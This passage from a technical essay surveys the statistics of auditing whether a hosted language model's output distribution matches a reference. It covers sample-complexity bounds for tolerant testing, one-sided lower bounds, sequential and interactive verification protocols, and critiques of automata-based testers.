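The first row could be a single next token under top-20 sampling, where tolerance needs almost no extra outputs. Testing is also practical for a question with a thousand possible one-word answers. The last row is a 100-token completion from the Qwen vocabulary of 151,643 tokens. Even √n is about 10²⁵⁹, so nobody can run either test on the full list of completions from counts alone. These numbers are for a test that must also accept good models; rejecting a bad one can take far fewer outputs.

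*When Are Trade-Off Functions Testable from Finite Samples?* (2026) restates the same result as the smallest difference that a fixed number of samples can detect. With m samples and n possible outputs, an exact-equality test detects a distance of order n^(1/4)/√m. For a tolerant test, if e1 is a fixed fraction of e2, the gap between the thresholds has to be of order √(n/m), up to log factors. With a million possible outputs and ten million samples, the detectable distance is about 0.01 and the required gap is about 0.3. An auditor could therefore detect a tiny departure from the reference and still be unable to tell whether the distance was nearer to 0.2 or 0.4.

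### Why tolerance needs nearly the whole list

Computing the distance from observed frequencies is unreliable when there are many possible outputs, because the frequencies would differ from the reference even if the model matched it exactly. Suppose the model and the reference are both uniform on a million outputs. In a million draws from the model, about 37% of the outputs never occur and others occur two or three times. The l1 distance between the observed frequencies and the reference is then about 0.74, although the distance between the model and the reference is 0.

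The error depends on the model, so subtracting 0.74 from the result would not correct it. At a million draws, the observed frequencies give an l1 distance from the reference of 0.81 for the spiked model and 0.80 for the rippled model. The true distances are 0.2 and 0.4, so the auditor would rank the two models in the wrong order. Repeating the experiment would give the same ranking, because random variation in these estimates is only about 0.001 at this sample size.

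Better methods exist, but they do not get far below n samples. Gregory and Paul Valiant's *Estimating the Unseen* showed that order n/log n samples are necessary and sufficient for two related problems, estimating a distribution's entropy and estimating the number of outputs it can produce. Neither quantity changes if the outputs are renamed, so all the useful evidence is in the sample's "fingerprint", which is the number of outputs that occurred once, the number that occurred twice, and so on. Distance from a uniform reference is also unchanged by renaming. *The Power of Linear Estimators* (Valiant and Valiant, 2011) estimated that distance to within e using order n/(e² log n) samples, and no method improves on this by more than a constant factor when e is fixed.

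Very different distributions can produce nearly the same fingerprint. The expected number of matching pairs depends on the sum of the squared probabilities, the number of matching triples on the sum of the cubes, and so on. These sums are the moments of the distribution. For example, a patchy model could give 84% of the outputs probability 1/n, 8% probability 2/n and 8% probability 0. This model is at l1 distance 0.16 (TV 0.08) from the uniform reference, so the test must accept it. But its squared probabilities sum to 1.16/n and its cubes to 1.48/n², exactly as in the rippled model.

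The expected numbers of pairs and triples are therefore the same for these two models. The first difference is in the expected number of groups of four matching draws. With a list of a million items and 100,000 draws, that number is about 8.3 for the rippled model and 8.8 for the patchy one, which is far too close to tell the models apart. About 30,000 draws were enough to tell the rippled model from the uniform reference.

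The proof by Canonne and colleagues extends this idea from three moments to a number proportional to log n. They construct two random procedures for assigning probabilities to the outputs. One produces distributions within e1 of uniform, the other produces distributions farther than e2 from uniform, and the two procedures match in that many moments. For sample sizes below the lower bound, this matching keeps the two distributions of the full table of counts within 0.05 of each other in TV, so a test that uses only the counts cannot reliably tell the procedures apart. The remaining step is to calculate how far apart e1 and e2 can be while the moments still agree, which is a polynomial approximation problem.

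With each further moment that agrees, the auditor must rely on larger groups of matching draws. Groups of k become common only when m is around n^(1−1/k), which is √n for pairs, n^(3/4) for groups of four, and approaches n as k grows. The statistic Z uses only the first two moments. Canonne and colleagues suggest that closing the remaining log n gap may require a statistic that uses higher moments.

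Polynomials can also reduce the number of samples an estimator needs by a factor of about log n. Jiao, Han and Weissman (2017), in *Minimax Estimation of the L1 Distance*, trace the error of observed frequencies to the sharp corner of |p − q| at p = q, where chance differences in either direction count as distance. Their estimator uses half of the data to decide whether each output's p is clearly above q, clearly below it, or too close to q to tell. If p is clearly above or below q, the estimator uses the observed difference in the other half. Otherwise, it replaces |p − q| with a smooth polynomial that the auditor can estimate without systematic error. With m samples, this estimator is about as accurate as observed frequencies would be with m·ln m samples.

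This estimator also works in cases the theorem may not cover. The upper bound of Canonne and colleagues holds only when e1 is at most some fixed fraction of e2, which the proof does not specify. The running example, where e1 is half of e2, may not meet this condition. An auditor can instead estimate the distance to within 0.1 and compare it with 0.3, the midpoint between e1 and e2. By the formula of Jiao and colleagues, again without constants, this takes about 6.4 million samples for a list of a million. The figures in the tables are therefore accurate to within an order of magnitude at best.

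A test with a weaker requirement can use fewer than n/log n samples. *Replicable Uniformity Testing* (2024) requires only that two runs on fresh samples usually agree, including when the model's distance from the reference lies between the thresholds. The test may give either verdict on such a model as long as the verdict is stable, and it needs far fewer than n samples. A provider would then seldom pass one day and fail the next, but a model very close to the reference could still fail every time.

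### How much tolerance comes free

If the accept threshold e1 is small enough that the tolerance term is no larger than √n/e2², the test needs the same number of samples as an exact-equality test, up to a constant factor. Canonne and colleagues calculate that this holds for e1 up to the smaller of 1/√n and e2/n^(1/4). Earlier tests were known to allow e1 up to e2/√n.

For a million outputs and e2 = 0.4, the free tolerance is 0.001 in l1 (TV 0.0005), compared with 0.0004 under the earlier result. This is probably too little for hosted models, because BF16 rounding noise typically moves the top token's probability by several times that much. The other tokens' probabilities must change by the same total in the opposite direction, so the l1 distance is at least twice the top token's change. The free tolerance is 0.19 for a list of 20 outputs, almost the whole accept threshold of the running example,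 and about 10⁻²⁵⁹ for 100-token completions.

### When the auditor can only sample the reference

If the reference is also unknown, as when an auditor compares two commercial endpoints, the number of samples needed has an additional term of order n^(2/3)/e2^(4/3). Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013) designed an exact-equality test that achieves the best possible sample count in this setting. For a million possible outputs and e2 = 0.4, the term is about 33,900, more than five times the number of samples needed with a known reference.

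The test needs extra outputs because the auditor cannot yet recognise which outputs are frequent. Suppose two models each give half of their probability to the same 10,000 common outputs, and each spreads the rest over 500,000 rare outputs that the other model never produces. The l1 distance is 1 (TV 0.5). An auditor who knew one of the models would notice the difference almost immediately, because half of the other model's outputs would have probability zero under the known one.

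An auditor who knows neither model has to compare repeats within each sample with repeats between the two samples. With 6,000 draws from each model, the rare outputs produce about 18 repeats within the samples and none between them, whereas two identical models would produce about 18 of each. But the common outputs produce about 900 repeats within the samples and 900 between them, and chance changes the difference between those counts by about 40. This variation hides the difference of 18 until the auditor has drawn enough outputs to identify the common ones. That takes a constant multiple of n^(2/3) draws, where n is the number of possible outputs. For a million possible outputs, n^(2/3) is 10,000.

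With a known reference, the auditor can remove this problem before the test starts by splitting each frequent output into several artificial copies. Canonne and colleagues take this method from earlier work by Diakonikolas and Kane. Whenever the output occurs in either sample, the auditor assigns it to one of its copies at random. No copy then has a high reference probability, the l1 distance is unchanged, and the list of outputs at most doubles in length. Without knowing the reference, the auditor cannot tell in advance how many copies each output needs.

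The additional term matters mainly for exact-equality tests. At the lower bound, it is the largest term in the first three rows of the table's last column, but at accept thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2 the term for tolerance is larger. Knowing the reference therefore does not change the order of the number of outputs needed in the running example.

### When the reference is peaked

All these costs are for the worst reference on a list of n outputs, which is the uniform one. Language models usually concentrate their probability on far fewer outputs than they could produce, and a known reference of that kind is cheaper to test against. Valiant and Valiant, in *An Automatic Inequality Prover and Instance Optimal Identity Testing*, worked out the cost of an exact-equality test for each reference separately. Apart from unusual cases, it is of order ‖q‖₂⸝₃/e2², where

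‖q‖₂⸝₃ = (Σ qᵢ^(2/3))^(3/2)

This 2/3-norm equals √n for a uniform reference and is smaller for every other reference on the same list. The precise theorem also leaves out the most probable output and the rarest outputs, up to a total probability proportional to e2. It can leave out the rarest outputs because a test can check them as a group, by counting how often any of them occurs.

For tolerant tests, Canonne and colleagues again remove the rarest outputs, then replace n with two properties of the reference. They multiply the r² term by the 1/2-norm, (Σ √qᵢ)², which measures how many samples it takes to learn the distribution. They multiply the r term by the number of outputs that remain. Both properties are about n for a uniform reference. The bounds match up to log factors, but the proof of the upper bound needs e1 to be smaller than e2 by a factor that grows with log n, which excludes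 the running example.

Suppose that 1,000 outputs of a million-output list share 99% of the probability equally, and the other 999,000 share the remaining 1%. Testing exact equality then takes about 190 samples instead of 6,250, because the rare outputs drop out of the calculation and the reference behaves like a list of 1,000. The theorem of Canonne and colleagues may not apply to the running example, but the estimator of Jiao and colleagues gives a usable figure because its accuracy also depends on the reference. With that estimator, estimating the distance to within 0.1 takes about 13,000 samples, compared with 6.4 million for a uniform reference.

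An auditor does not have to know in advance how concentrated a model's output distribution is. *Exploring the Gap between Tolerant and Non-tolerant Distribution Testing* (Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues, 2021) gives a procedure that learns a distribution from a number of samples proportional to the size of the smallest set holding nearly all of its probability, and it does not require that size as an input. This would help with the Feynman prompt at temperature 0, which gave only 80 different completions. If those 80 hold nearly all of the probability, the test has to cover only about 80 outputs, and the formula for the running example gives about 125 samples.

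At higher temperatures, concentration helps less because the small uncertainty at each token multiplies. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens at every step, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 regardless of the preceding text, which makes it more predictable than most models. The 2/3-norm is about 1.23 for one step and 1.23^100, or about 930 million, for 100 steps, before removing the rarest strings. The resulting bound for an exact-equality test at e2 = 0.4 is about 6 billion samples. That is about a million times fewer than a uniform choice between two tokens would need, but still too many to buy.

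These savings depend on knowing the reference. *Local minimax rates for closeness testing of discrete distributions* (2019) finds that testing is substantially harder across a wide range of distributions when the auditor can only sample the reference. According to a comparison by Acharya and colleagues, which Valiant and Valiant cite, if k samples would separate two distributions that the auditor knows, then k^(3/2) samples are enough when both are unknown, up to log factors, and some cases need at least k^(7/6). For k = 1,000, these bounds are about 32,000 and 3,200, ignoring log factors.

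### Tolerance for other properties

An auditor may want to test a property other than closeness to one reference, such as whether a model can produce more than a certain number of different outputs. Chakraborty and colleagues showed that if renaming the outputs does not affect the property, and an exact test needs k samples, then a tolerant test needs at most about k², up to log factors. Uniformity comes close to this limit, since an exact test needs about √n samples and a tolerant test needs about n/log n.

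Renaming outputs can change whether a distribution equals a particular non-uniform reference, so that result does not cover most identity tests. Chakraborty and colleagues have a partial result for such properties: if every distribution with the property spreads its probability widely over the list, even an exact test needs at least order √n samples. Order n samples are enough to learn any distribution on the list, and therefore to test any property with tolerance, so adding tolerance again increases the number of samples needed at most quadratically.

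They knew of no property of distributions for which tolerance increases the number of samples needed by more than this. Larger increases occur in other kinds of testing. *Mildly Exponential Lower Bounds on Tolerant Testers for Monotonicity, Unateness, and Juntas* (2023) proves that for some properties of yes-or-no functions, tolerant tests that choose all their queries in advance need a number of queries exponential in a power of the input size. For graphs, the increase depends on the property. *A Tolerant Independent Set Tester* (2025) achieves tolerance with almost no increase for one property, and cites another for which the difference is nearly exponential.

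## Why rejecting takes less evidence than accepting

TV distance is the largest difference in probability on any event, so one event with a large difference is enough to prove that a model is far from its reference. To show that a model is close, the auditor has to rule out a large difference on every event. An auditor who sees only outputs can need a few hundred of them to reject a model in a setting where accepting one takes millions.

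Suppose the reference refuses a certain request in 10% of its answers and the audited model refuses it in 40%. The TV is then at least 0.30 (l1 0.6). The auditor sees only the share of refusals in a sample of m outputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, that share exceeds the true probability by more than t with probability at most exp(−2mt²), which is 5% for m = 150 and t = 0.10. If 60 of 150 outputs are refusals, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the model refuses at least 30% of the time, which means the TV is at least 0.20 (l1 0.4). This calculation doesn't depend on the number of possible outputs, so 150 outputs are enough for completions of any length.

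A sample of 150 outputs contains at least 60 refusals only about half the time. For a 95% chance of certifying a TV of 0.20, the auditor needs about 600 outputs by Hoeffding's inequality, or about 250 with exact binomial probabilities. But under the two-threshold rule, the auditor can reject as soon as the TV is clearly above the accept threshold of 0.10 (l1 0.2), and 150 outputs are enough to show this at least 95% of the time.

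An auditor with a local copy of the reference can easily measure its refusal rate, since 100,000 outputs determine it to within about 0.004. If both models are available only through commercial interfaces, the auditor needs about 300 outputs from each for the same margin of 0.10.

### Any score fixed in advance gives a lower bound

The same argument works for any function that turns an output into a number, such as its length, a grade from another language model, or a classifier's guess at which model wrote it. Applying one function to the outputs of both models cannot increase the TV between them, so the TV between the scores is a lower bound on the TV between the outputs. For a classifier, the bound has a simple form. If it correctly assigns a share A₀ of the reference's outputs and a share A₁ of the audited model's, then

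TV ≥ A₀ + A₁ − 1

A classifier that is right on 70% of one model's outputs and 65% of the other's shows that the total-variation distance between the models is at least 0.35, apart from sampling error.

*High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (Michel and Näf, 2020) accounts for the sampling error. It defines a high-probability lower bound as a number, computed from the data, that exceeds the true TV with probability at most α. One of the paper's bounds is the observed value of A₀ + A₁ − 1 minus a multiple of its standard deviation (1.645 for α = 5%). The paper proves that, for any fixed score, this bound's error rate is at most α in the limit of large samples. A bound can satisfy the definition and still be uninformative, as one that always returns 0 does.

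Their main example shows how much the classifier's cutoff matters. One distribution is a standard normal in 12 dimensions, and the other is the same except that 1% of its draws come from a normal centred elsewhere, much as if a provider diverted one request in a hundred. They trained a random forest to recognise draws from the second distribution, then tested it on 10,000 draws from each. At the usual cutoff of 0.5, it classified as coming from the second distribution 4,879 draws from the first and 4,850 from the second, which is no evidence of a difference. At a cutoff of 0.7, the counts were 13 and 75.

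The lower bound at the 0.5 cutoff is 0. Fixing the cutoff at 0.7 beforehand would have given about 0.0047. Michel and Näf's bound, which searches all cutoffs and corrects for the search, gives 0.0022. The true TV is about 0.0097, by the formula for mixtures.

The high cutoff works better because it isolates outputs that the reference almost never produces, which are much stronger evidence than small shifts in the frequency of common outputs. With N observations, the smallest TV that an ideal score can detect shrinks almost in proportion to 1/N if the extra outputs are impossible under the reference, but only in proportion to 1/√N if the two models produce the same outputs with different probabilities. For example, if an auditor draws just two outputs and the reference could have produced neither, the TV is above 0.22 (l1 0.44) with 95% confidence, because a model closer than that would produce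 two such outputs less than 5% of the time.

The auditor must choose the event or score without looking at the outputs that will test it. Otherwise the event could be "the output is one of these 150 strings", which has an observed share of 100% and a negligible probability under the reference, even if the two models are identical. Michel and Näf therefore split the data, training the classifier on one part and computing the bound on the other. An auditor can also list many events beforehand and divide the error probability among them. With 1,000 events, a margin of 0.10 takes about 500 outputs, compared with 150 for a single event.

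### Why there is no matching upper bound

No score gives an upper bound on the TV. Two models can have the same distribution of answer lengths and no answer in common. Adding more scores does not solve the problem. In the earlier example, the model never produces half of the outputs of a uniform reference. With a million outputs, its TV from the reference is 0.5 (l1 distance 1), but an event that contains half of the outputs, chosen without knowledge of the model, has probability 0.5 under the reference and usually between 0.499 and 0.501 under the model. An auditor who checked a thousand such events would find no difference much above 0.002.

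The auditor can still detect this model from repeated outputs, but that takes on the order of √n samples for a list of n outputs. Rejecting therefore takes few samples only when the auditor can name an event that accounts for much of the difference. Refusals, failed compilations and wrong answers are good candidates when a provider has substituted a weaker model, but not when the difference is made up of small differences across the whole list.

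If there are enough possible outputs, a fixed number of draws cannot establish a useful upper bound on TV, even when the model matches the reference exactly. Suppose the reference is uniform over 10¹² outputs. One provider serves it faithfully, and another serves only a billion of those outputs, chosen at random, each with equal probability. The second provider is at TV 0.999 from the reference. In 1,000 draws from it, the chance that any output repeats is about 0.0005, and without a repeat the draws look exactly like draws from the reference. Any procedure would therefore report an upper bound below 0.999 almost as often for the second provider as for the first. If its bounds can be wrong at most 5% of the time, it can give the first provider a bound below 0.999 only about 5% of the time.

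Donoho's *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (1988) describes the same asymmetry for other quantities. A statistician can say with 95% confidence that a distribution has at least three peaks, but generally not that it has at most three, because an extra peak can be too small to affect the data. Donoho's method collects all the distributions that the data cannot rule out and reports the lowest value of the quantity among them. If that collection contains the true distribution 95% of the time, the lowest value is a valid lower bound at least 95% of the time. The highest value is usually useless as an upper bound, because some distribution in the collection has a huge number of peaks.

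The same reasoning applies to total-variation distance. A change too fine for the sample to reveal can greatly increase the distance from the reference but only slightly reduce it. With a finite number n of possible outputs, an informative upper bound on the distance is possible, but in the worst case it requires a sample size of order n/log n.

### Stopping early

So far the auditor has fixed the number of outputs beforehand. A sequential test instead checks the evidence after every output and stops when it is sufficient. Each check adds a chance of error, so Fawzi, Garivier and colleagues (2022) divide the allowed error δ among the checks in *Sequential algorithms for testing identity and closeness of distributions*. Each check's share is proportional to 1/(t(t + 1)), where t is the number of outputs so far. These fractions sum to 1, so the total chance of error stays below δ however long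 the test runs.

In the refusal example, an auditor using this rule can conclude that the TV distance is above 0.10 after about 165 outputs if the model refuses 40% of the time, close to the fixed design's 150. If the model refuses 90% of the time, about eight outputs are enough. The auditor does not need to know the refusal rate in advance.

Fawzi and colleagues study tests that must accept an identical model and reject one at TV ε or more. For a short list, a small δ and two unknown models, the leading terms are:

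| Test | Outputs from each model | With ε = 0.2, δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sample | 4 ln(1/δ)/ε² | 690 |
| Sequential, models identical | ln(1/δ)/ε² | 170 |
| Sequential, true TV is d = 0.8 | ln(1/δ)/d² | 11 |

The number of samples needed to reject a model depends on its true distance from the reference and falls quickly as that distance grows. The number needed to accept a model depends on ε, the smallest difference the auditor wants to catch, and is no lower for a model that is very close to the reference. When ε = 0, the test eventually rejects if there is any difference, but it should run forever if there is none, because no finite sample can show that two models are identical.

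The reduction in samples is smaller on longer lists. When the true TV is 0.8 instead of 0.2, the n^(2/3) term in the sample count falls by a factor of about 6, while the √n term falls by a factor of 16. If the true distance is close to ε, Fawzi and colleagues prove that no sequential test improves on a fixed sample size by more than a constant factor. Their tests are also not tolerant, so they do not avoid the extra samples needed to accept a model that differs slightly from the reference.

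### Different error rates for the two mistakes

A false rejection accuses an honest provider, and a false acceptance leaves a bad one in place until the next audit. An auditor may want to make one of these mistakes much rarer than the other. Take an event with probability 0.10 under the reference. A model at the accept threshold of TV 0.10 can raise this to 0.20, and a model at the reject threshold of TV 0.20 can raise it to 0.30. To separate those two cases, the auditor needs roughly the following numbers of outputs:

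| False rejections | False acceptances | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 200 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 400 |
| 5% | 0.1% | 420 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 160 |

The last row suits an auditor who tests many providers repeatedly. Each audit misses half of the models at the reject threshold on this event, but five independent audits together miss only 3%. An honest provider has at most a 0.5% chance of a false rejection across all five.

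When a test covers a whole list of possible outputs, it needs more samples to limit false rejections than to limit false acceptances to the same rate. Fawzi and colleagues analyse a test that computes the TV between the observed frequencies and a uniform reference, and rejects if it is above half the reject threshold. This test accepts a bad model only if the sample understates the difference on the event where that model differs most from the reference. But it rejects a good model if chance pushes any one of up to 2ⁿ events over the cutoff, where n is the number of possible outputs. For 20 possible outputs and a reject threshold of TV 0.2 (l1 0.4), their formula gives about 185 samples to keep false acceptances at 5% and about 875 to keep false rejections at 5%. With 875 samples, the false acceptance rate is already below 0.1%. Reducing false rejections to 0.1% as well raises the total to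 about 1,070.

For long lists, the best tests need fewer extra samples to reach a low error rate than repeating a test and taking the majority answer. Lowering the error rate from 5% to 0.1% multiplies the n^(2/3) part of their sample count by about 1.3 and the √n part by about 1.5, whereas the majority method needs about 2.3 times as many repetitions.

### When the provider helps

A provider that wants to pass has a reason to cooperate, and it knows far more about its model than the auditor does. In an interactive proof, a prover who knows the distribution but may lie tries to convince a verifier who has only a few samples. Chiesa and Gur (2017), in *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing*, introduced this idea for distributions. Applied to the running example, their basic protocol has three steps:

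1. The provider sends a list of all n possible outputs with the probability its model gives to each.
2. The auditor computes the distance between this list and the reference, which takes no outputs, and rejects if it is above l1 0.2 (TV 0.1).
3. The auditor draws outputs from the model and tests whether they match the list, using an exact-equality test that rejects at l1 0.2 or more.

Sending a false list doesn't help a provider whose model is far from the reference. If the model is at l1 distance 0.4 or more from the reference and the list is within 0.2 of the reference, then the list is at least 0.2 from the model, and step 3 detects the mismatch with high probability. The provider must send the list before the auditor draws samples, because otherwise it could fit the list to the outputs it had just served.

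The cooperation lets the auditor replace a tolerant test with an exact-equality test, which takes on the order of √n/0.2² outputs, where n is the number of possible outputs. For a million possible outputs, that is 25,000, ignoring constant factors, while an auditor working alone would need between 113,000 and 1.6 million. For a billion, it is about 790,000 instead of at least 75 million. For 100-token completions, neither the list nor the test is feasible.

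Step 3 also requires a very accurate list. At this sample size, the test tolerates only the amount of error that Canonne and colleagues calculated, which ordinary rounding noise can exceed. The provider must therefore describe the distribution it actually serves, including the effects of batching, not just the one its weights imply. Kernels that give the same result at every batch size would make this easier.

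*How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (Herman and Rothblum, 2024) removes the need to send the whole list. The test in step 3 needs only the claimed probabilities of the outputs the auditor draws and some samples from the claimed distribution. But if the auditor simply asked for those probabilities, it would have no protection against a provider that changed its answers to suit the questions or claimed probabilities that did not sum to 1.

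The solution is a hash tree, a standard structure in cryptography. The provider puts the claimed probability of each output at a leaf. Each node above is labelled with the sum of the two probabilities below it and a hash, or short fingerprint, of the two labels below it. The provider sends only the top label, whose probability must be 1. When the auditor asks about an output, the provider reveals the labels along the path from that leaf to the top, together with their neighbours, and the auditor checks the sums and hashes. For a million outputs, the path has 20 steps. To change an answer later, the provider would have to find two inputs with the same hash, which cryptographers assume is infeasible for well-chosen hash functions.

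The tree also lets the auditor sample from the claimed distribution. The auditor picks a random number between 0 and 1, and the provider reveals the first output at which the running total of probabilities reaches that number. The protocol takes four messages, and the auditor's samples, communication and computing time are all of order √n divided by the square of the gap between the thresholds, up to log factors. An honest provider that has to learn the distribution from samples needs about n samples. A provider that has the weights can compute the probabilities instead, but it must still fill in every leaf.

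The auditor can verify some properties without the cryptographic assumption. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) describes an earlier result by Herman and Rothblum, a two-message proof of a distribution's distance from uniform that takes about √n samples. The proof works only for properties that stay the same when the outputs are renamed, so it does not extend to most other references.

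### What cooperation cannot remove

In general, no prover can reduce the number of samples needed to accept below order √n. Chiesa and Gur prove this for a uniform reference, however long the prover's proof is. If the model is exactly uniform, the auditor already knows everything in an honest prover's answers and could write them without help. A protocol that needed fewer samples would therefore also work as a test without a prover, and no such test exists.

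*Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol for proving that a model is far from the reference. By contrast with proving closeness, the number of rounds does not depend on n. In each round, the auditor secretly flips a coin to decide whether to send the helper an output from the reference or from the audited model, then asks which it was. A helper who knows both distributions can answer correctly with probability up to (1 + TV)/2, so it cannot exaggerate the distance. The success rate is at most 55% at TV 0.10 and can reach 60% at TV 0.20. About 1,050 rounds distinguish these rates with a 5% error rate in each direction, whether the list has a thousand outputs or 10⁵¹⁸.

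The helper in effect supplies the event on which the two models differ most, which the auditor lacked earlier. A provider has no reason to prove its own model bad, so the helper would have to be someone else who knows both distributions. The helper must also be unable to look up where a text came from, because a host that logged its own outputs could recognise them and answer correctly even if the two distributions were identical.

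An auditor needs stronger access to the model to accept with fewer than order √n samples. In *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles*, Biswas, Bun and colleagues (2025) let the auditor name two outputs and receive one of them, drawn in proportion to their probabilities. With a prover, the number of samples and queries then grows only as a power of log n for any property that does not change when the outputs are renamed. For other properties, including closeness to a given reference, the paper notes a protocol that uses order √(log n) queries, but the prover's message is longer than the list of outputs.

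Comparing the probabilities of pairs of outputs is not enough without some absolute probability. Biswas and colleagues give the example of two models, one uniform over n^(1/4) outputs and the other uniform over √n. Within each model, any two possible outputs are equally likely, so a prover could describe one model as the other and pass every comparison.

### When both models' probabilities are readable

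The asymmetry disappears when the auditor can read the probability of any output under both models. The auditor can turn each output into a number between 0 and 1 whose average is the TV, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of that average equally in both directions. About 600 outputs are enough to accept at TV 0.10 and reject at TV 0.20 (l1 0.2 and 0.4) with a 5% error rate each way, however many outputs are possible. Reading only the reference's probabilities is not enough, because the n/log n sample requirement applies even when the auditor knows the reference in full. Price and colleagues could read both sets of probabilities when they compared vLLM and SGLang, two programs for serving language models, so they could estimate the distance itself and not just a lower bound.

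## Reducing strings of any length to a finite list

The sample counts so far depend on a finite list of possible outputs. A model that stops only when it draws an end-of-string token can write strings of any length, so its list is infinite unless the host sets a length limit. An auditor can still use a finite test if the reference gives little probability to long strings. *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages* (Agarwal, Singh and Thakkar, 2025) uses this idea to test against references given as weighted automata, and *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (October 2026) proposes it for language models. The idea is sound, but both papers state a stronger guarantee than their procedures can give and understate the resources required.

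### Weighted automata

A weighted automaton assigns a number to every string by multiplying weights as it moves between a fixed set of states. Suppose the simplest kind, with one state, writes "ha" with weight 0.99 and stops with weight 0.01. The string "hahaha" then has weight 0.99³ × 0.01, or about 0.0097. The weights of all strings, including the empty one, add up to 1, so the automaton defines a probability distribution over strings. In formal language theory, a probability distribution over strings is a stochastic language, and it is a rational stochastic language if a weighted automaton can compute it.

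With more states, the weight of the next symbol can depend on the text before it. Each symbol has a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the weight of moving from state i to state j while writing that symbol. The weight of a string is the product of a row of starting weights, the matrices of its symbols in order, and a column of stopping weights. This product adds up the weights of all routes through the states that write the string.

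The automaton's individual weights do not have to be probabilities. *Stochastic Languages at Sub-stochastic Cost* (Agarwal and Thakkar, 2025) gives a three-state automaton in which the weights leaving one state add up to 7/6, although the weights of all strings add up to 1. *Rational stochastic languages* (Denis and Esposito, 2006) proves that when weights can be negative, no algorithm can decide for every automaton with rational weights whether it defines a probability distribution. With non-negative weights the check is easy, because an auditor can find the total by solving a system of linear equations. The tester assumes a reference with non-negative weights.

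Rational stochastic languages can approximate any distribution over finite strings as closely as desired in l1. Agarwal and Thakkar prove this by keeping a finite set of strings whose total probability exceeds 1 − e/2, dropping the rest and rescaling. The l1 distance is twice the dropped probability, so it is below e. An automaton can produce any finite list by giving each string its own path, but it may need a state for nearly every token of every string. The smallest number of states needed for a given accuracy is an open problem.

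*Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages* points out that the same approximation is not always possible in KL divergence. An automaton's probabilities fall exponentially with length, so if a distribution produces very long strings often enough, its KL divergence from every such automaton is infinite.

### From a transformer to an automaton

An auditor whose reference is a language model has no automaton to start from. Transformers are the type of neural network behind current language models, and *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* describes how to derive an automaton from one with a single layer. For each new token, the layer computes a weighted average of the vectors of the tokens so far. The paper rewrites this average as two running totals, its numerator and denominator, which a recurrent network can update token by token.

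The next step is to build a large table called a Hankel matrix. It has a row for every possible beginning of a string and a column for every ending, up to a chosen length. Each entry is the network's output for the joined string. If an automaton with r states computes the same function, the rank of the table is at most r. A low-rank approximation of the table therefore gives the weights of a small automaton that behaves similarly.

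This construction does not fully match what the tester requires. The running totals depend on the latest token, so the network has to restart them at every position or keep a separate pair for each token in the vocabulary. The low-rank approximation can also produce negative weights, which the tester does not allow. With Qwen's 151,643 tokens, and beginnings and endings of at most two tokens, the table has about 5 × 10²⁰ entries. Agarwal and colleagues cite the table's exponential growth as their reason for reporting no implementation or experiment.

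Having automata for both models would not make the distance easy to compute exactly either. *On Computing the Total Variation Distance of Hidden Markov Models* (Kiefer, 2018) shows that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of automata whose weights are probabilities, whether the TV distance exceeds a given threshold. It also shows that approximating the distance to very high precision is at least as hard as some very difficult counting problems. An auditor with thresholds at TV 0.1 and 0.2 needs much less precision. The two automata give the exact probability of any string, so 600 outputs are enough, just as they are when both models' probabilities are readable.

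For the truncation test itself, an auditor can sample from a local copy of the reference, instead of using an automaton, to estimate how often the reference's answers exceed a given length.

### How the tester works

The 2026 version of the tester has one distance parameter, e, in l1. It proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a length L such that the reference gives strings longer than L a total probability below e/3.
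2. Draw outputs from the audited model, and reject if more than a share e/3 of them are longer than L.
3. Run the finite tolerant test of Canonne and colleagues on the remaining outputs, with accept threshold e/3 and reject threshold e.

The 2025 version has no step 2. It discards the long outputs and tests the rest. Suppose a host samples from the reference on half of its requests and returns text much longer than L on the other half. The l1 distance is then close to 1 (TV 0.5). After the auditor discards the long outputs, the rest have exactly the distribution of the reference's short strings, so the test should accept a host that step 2 would detect immediately.

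### Where the guarantee fails

According to the theorems in both papers, the tester accepts with high probability when the l1 distance is below e and rejects when it is above e. No test can do this with a single threshold. For two examples of where this tester fails, let e be 0.3, so that the finite test accepts distances up to 0.1 and rejects distances of 0.3 or more.

Suppose first that neither model ever writes a string longer than L, and that the distance between them is 0.27 (TV 0.135). According to the theorem, the tester accepts. Step 2 gives no reason to reject, but 0.27 lies in the undecided interval of the finite test, which may give either answer. The proof misses this case because of a faulty inference: since long strings account for at most 2e/3 of a total below e, short ones must account for less than e/3. That would follow only if long strings accounted for at least 2e/3, and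 here they account for nothing.

Now suppose that each model assigns 9% of its probability to long strings that the other never produces. These contribute 0.18 to the l1 distance. If the short strings contribute another 0.15, the total is 0.33 (TV 0.165), and by the theorem the tester should reject. But 9% is below the 10% limit in step 2, and 0.15 is again in the undecided interval of the finite test. The proof shows only that the short strings differ by more than e/3, while the finite test is guaranteed to reject only when they differ by at least e.

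Step 2 can also reject a model that is identical to the reference. With e = 0.15, the limit on long outputs is 5%. The "ha" automaton produces more than 298 symbols 4.95% of the time, so L = 298 meets the condition in step 1. There are 299 strings up to that length, so the papers' formula, ignoring constants, gives a sample of about 800 outputs. In a sample that size, the share of long outputs exceeds 5% by chance more than 40% of the time.

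The description of the algorithm in *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages* gives a separate rejection threshold of 5e/3, but the theorem that follows uses e for both acceptance and rejection. The 5e/3 threshold is correct for a procedure that handles long strings properly. The acceptance threshold of e is unsupported, because the finite test is guaranteed to accept only at distances up to e/3.

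Both papers also understate the number of outputs needed. Apart from a factor for the error probability, they put it at order √n/e² + n/log n, where n is the number of strings up to length L. When the accept threshold is a fixed fraction of the reject threshold, as it is here, the lower bound of Canonne and colleagues is of order n/(e² log n). The papers' second term is therefore missing a factor of 1/e², which is 100 at e = 0.1. Agarwal and Thakkar restate the tester as needing only order √n/e² outputs, up to log factors, which is the number needed to test exact equality. They list efficient tests for language models as an open problem.

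### Choosing the cut-off length

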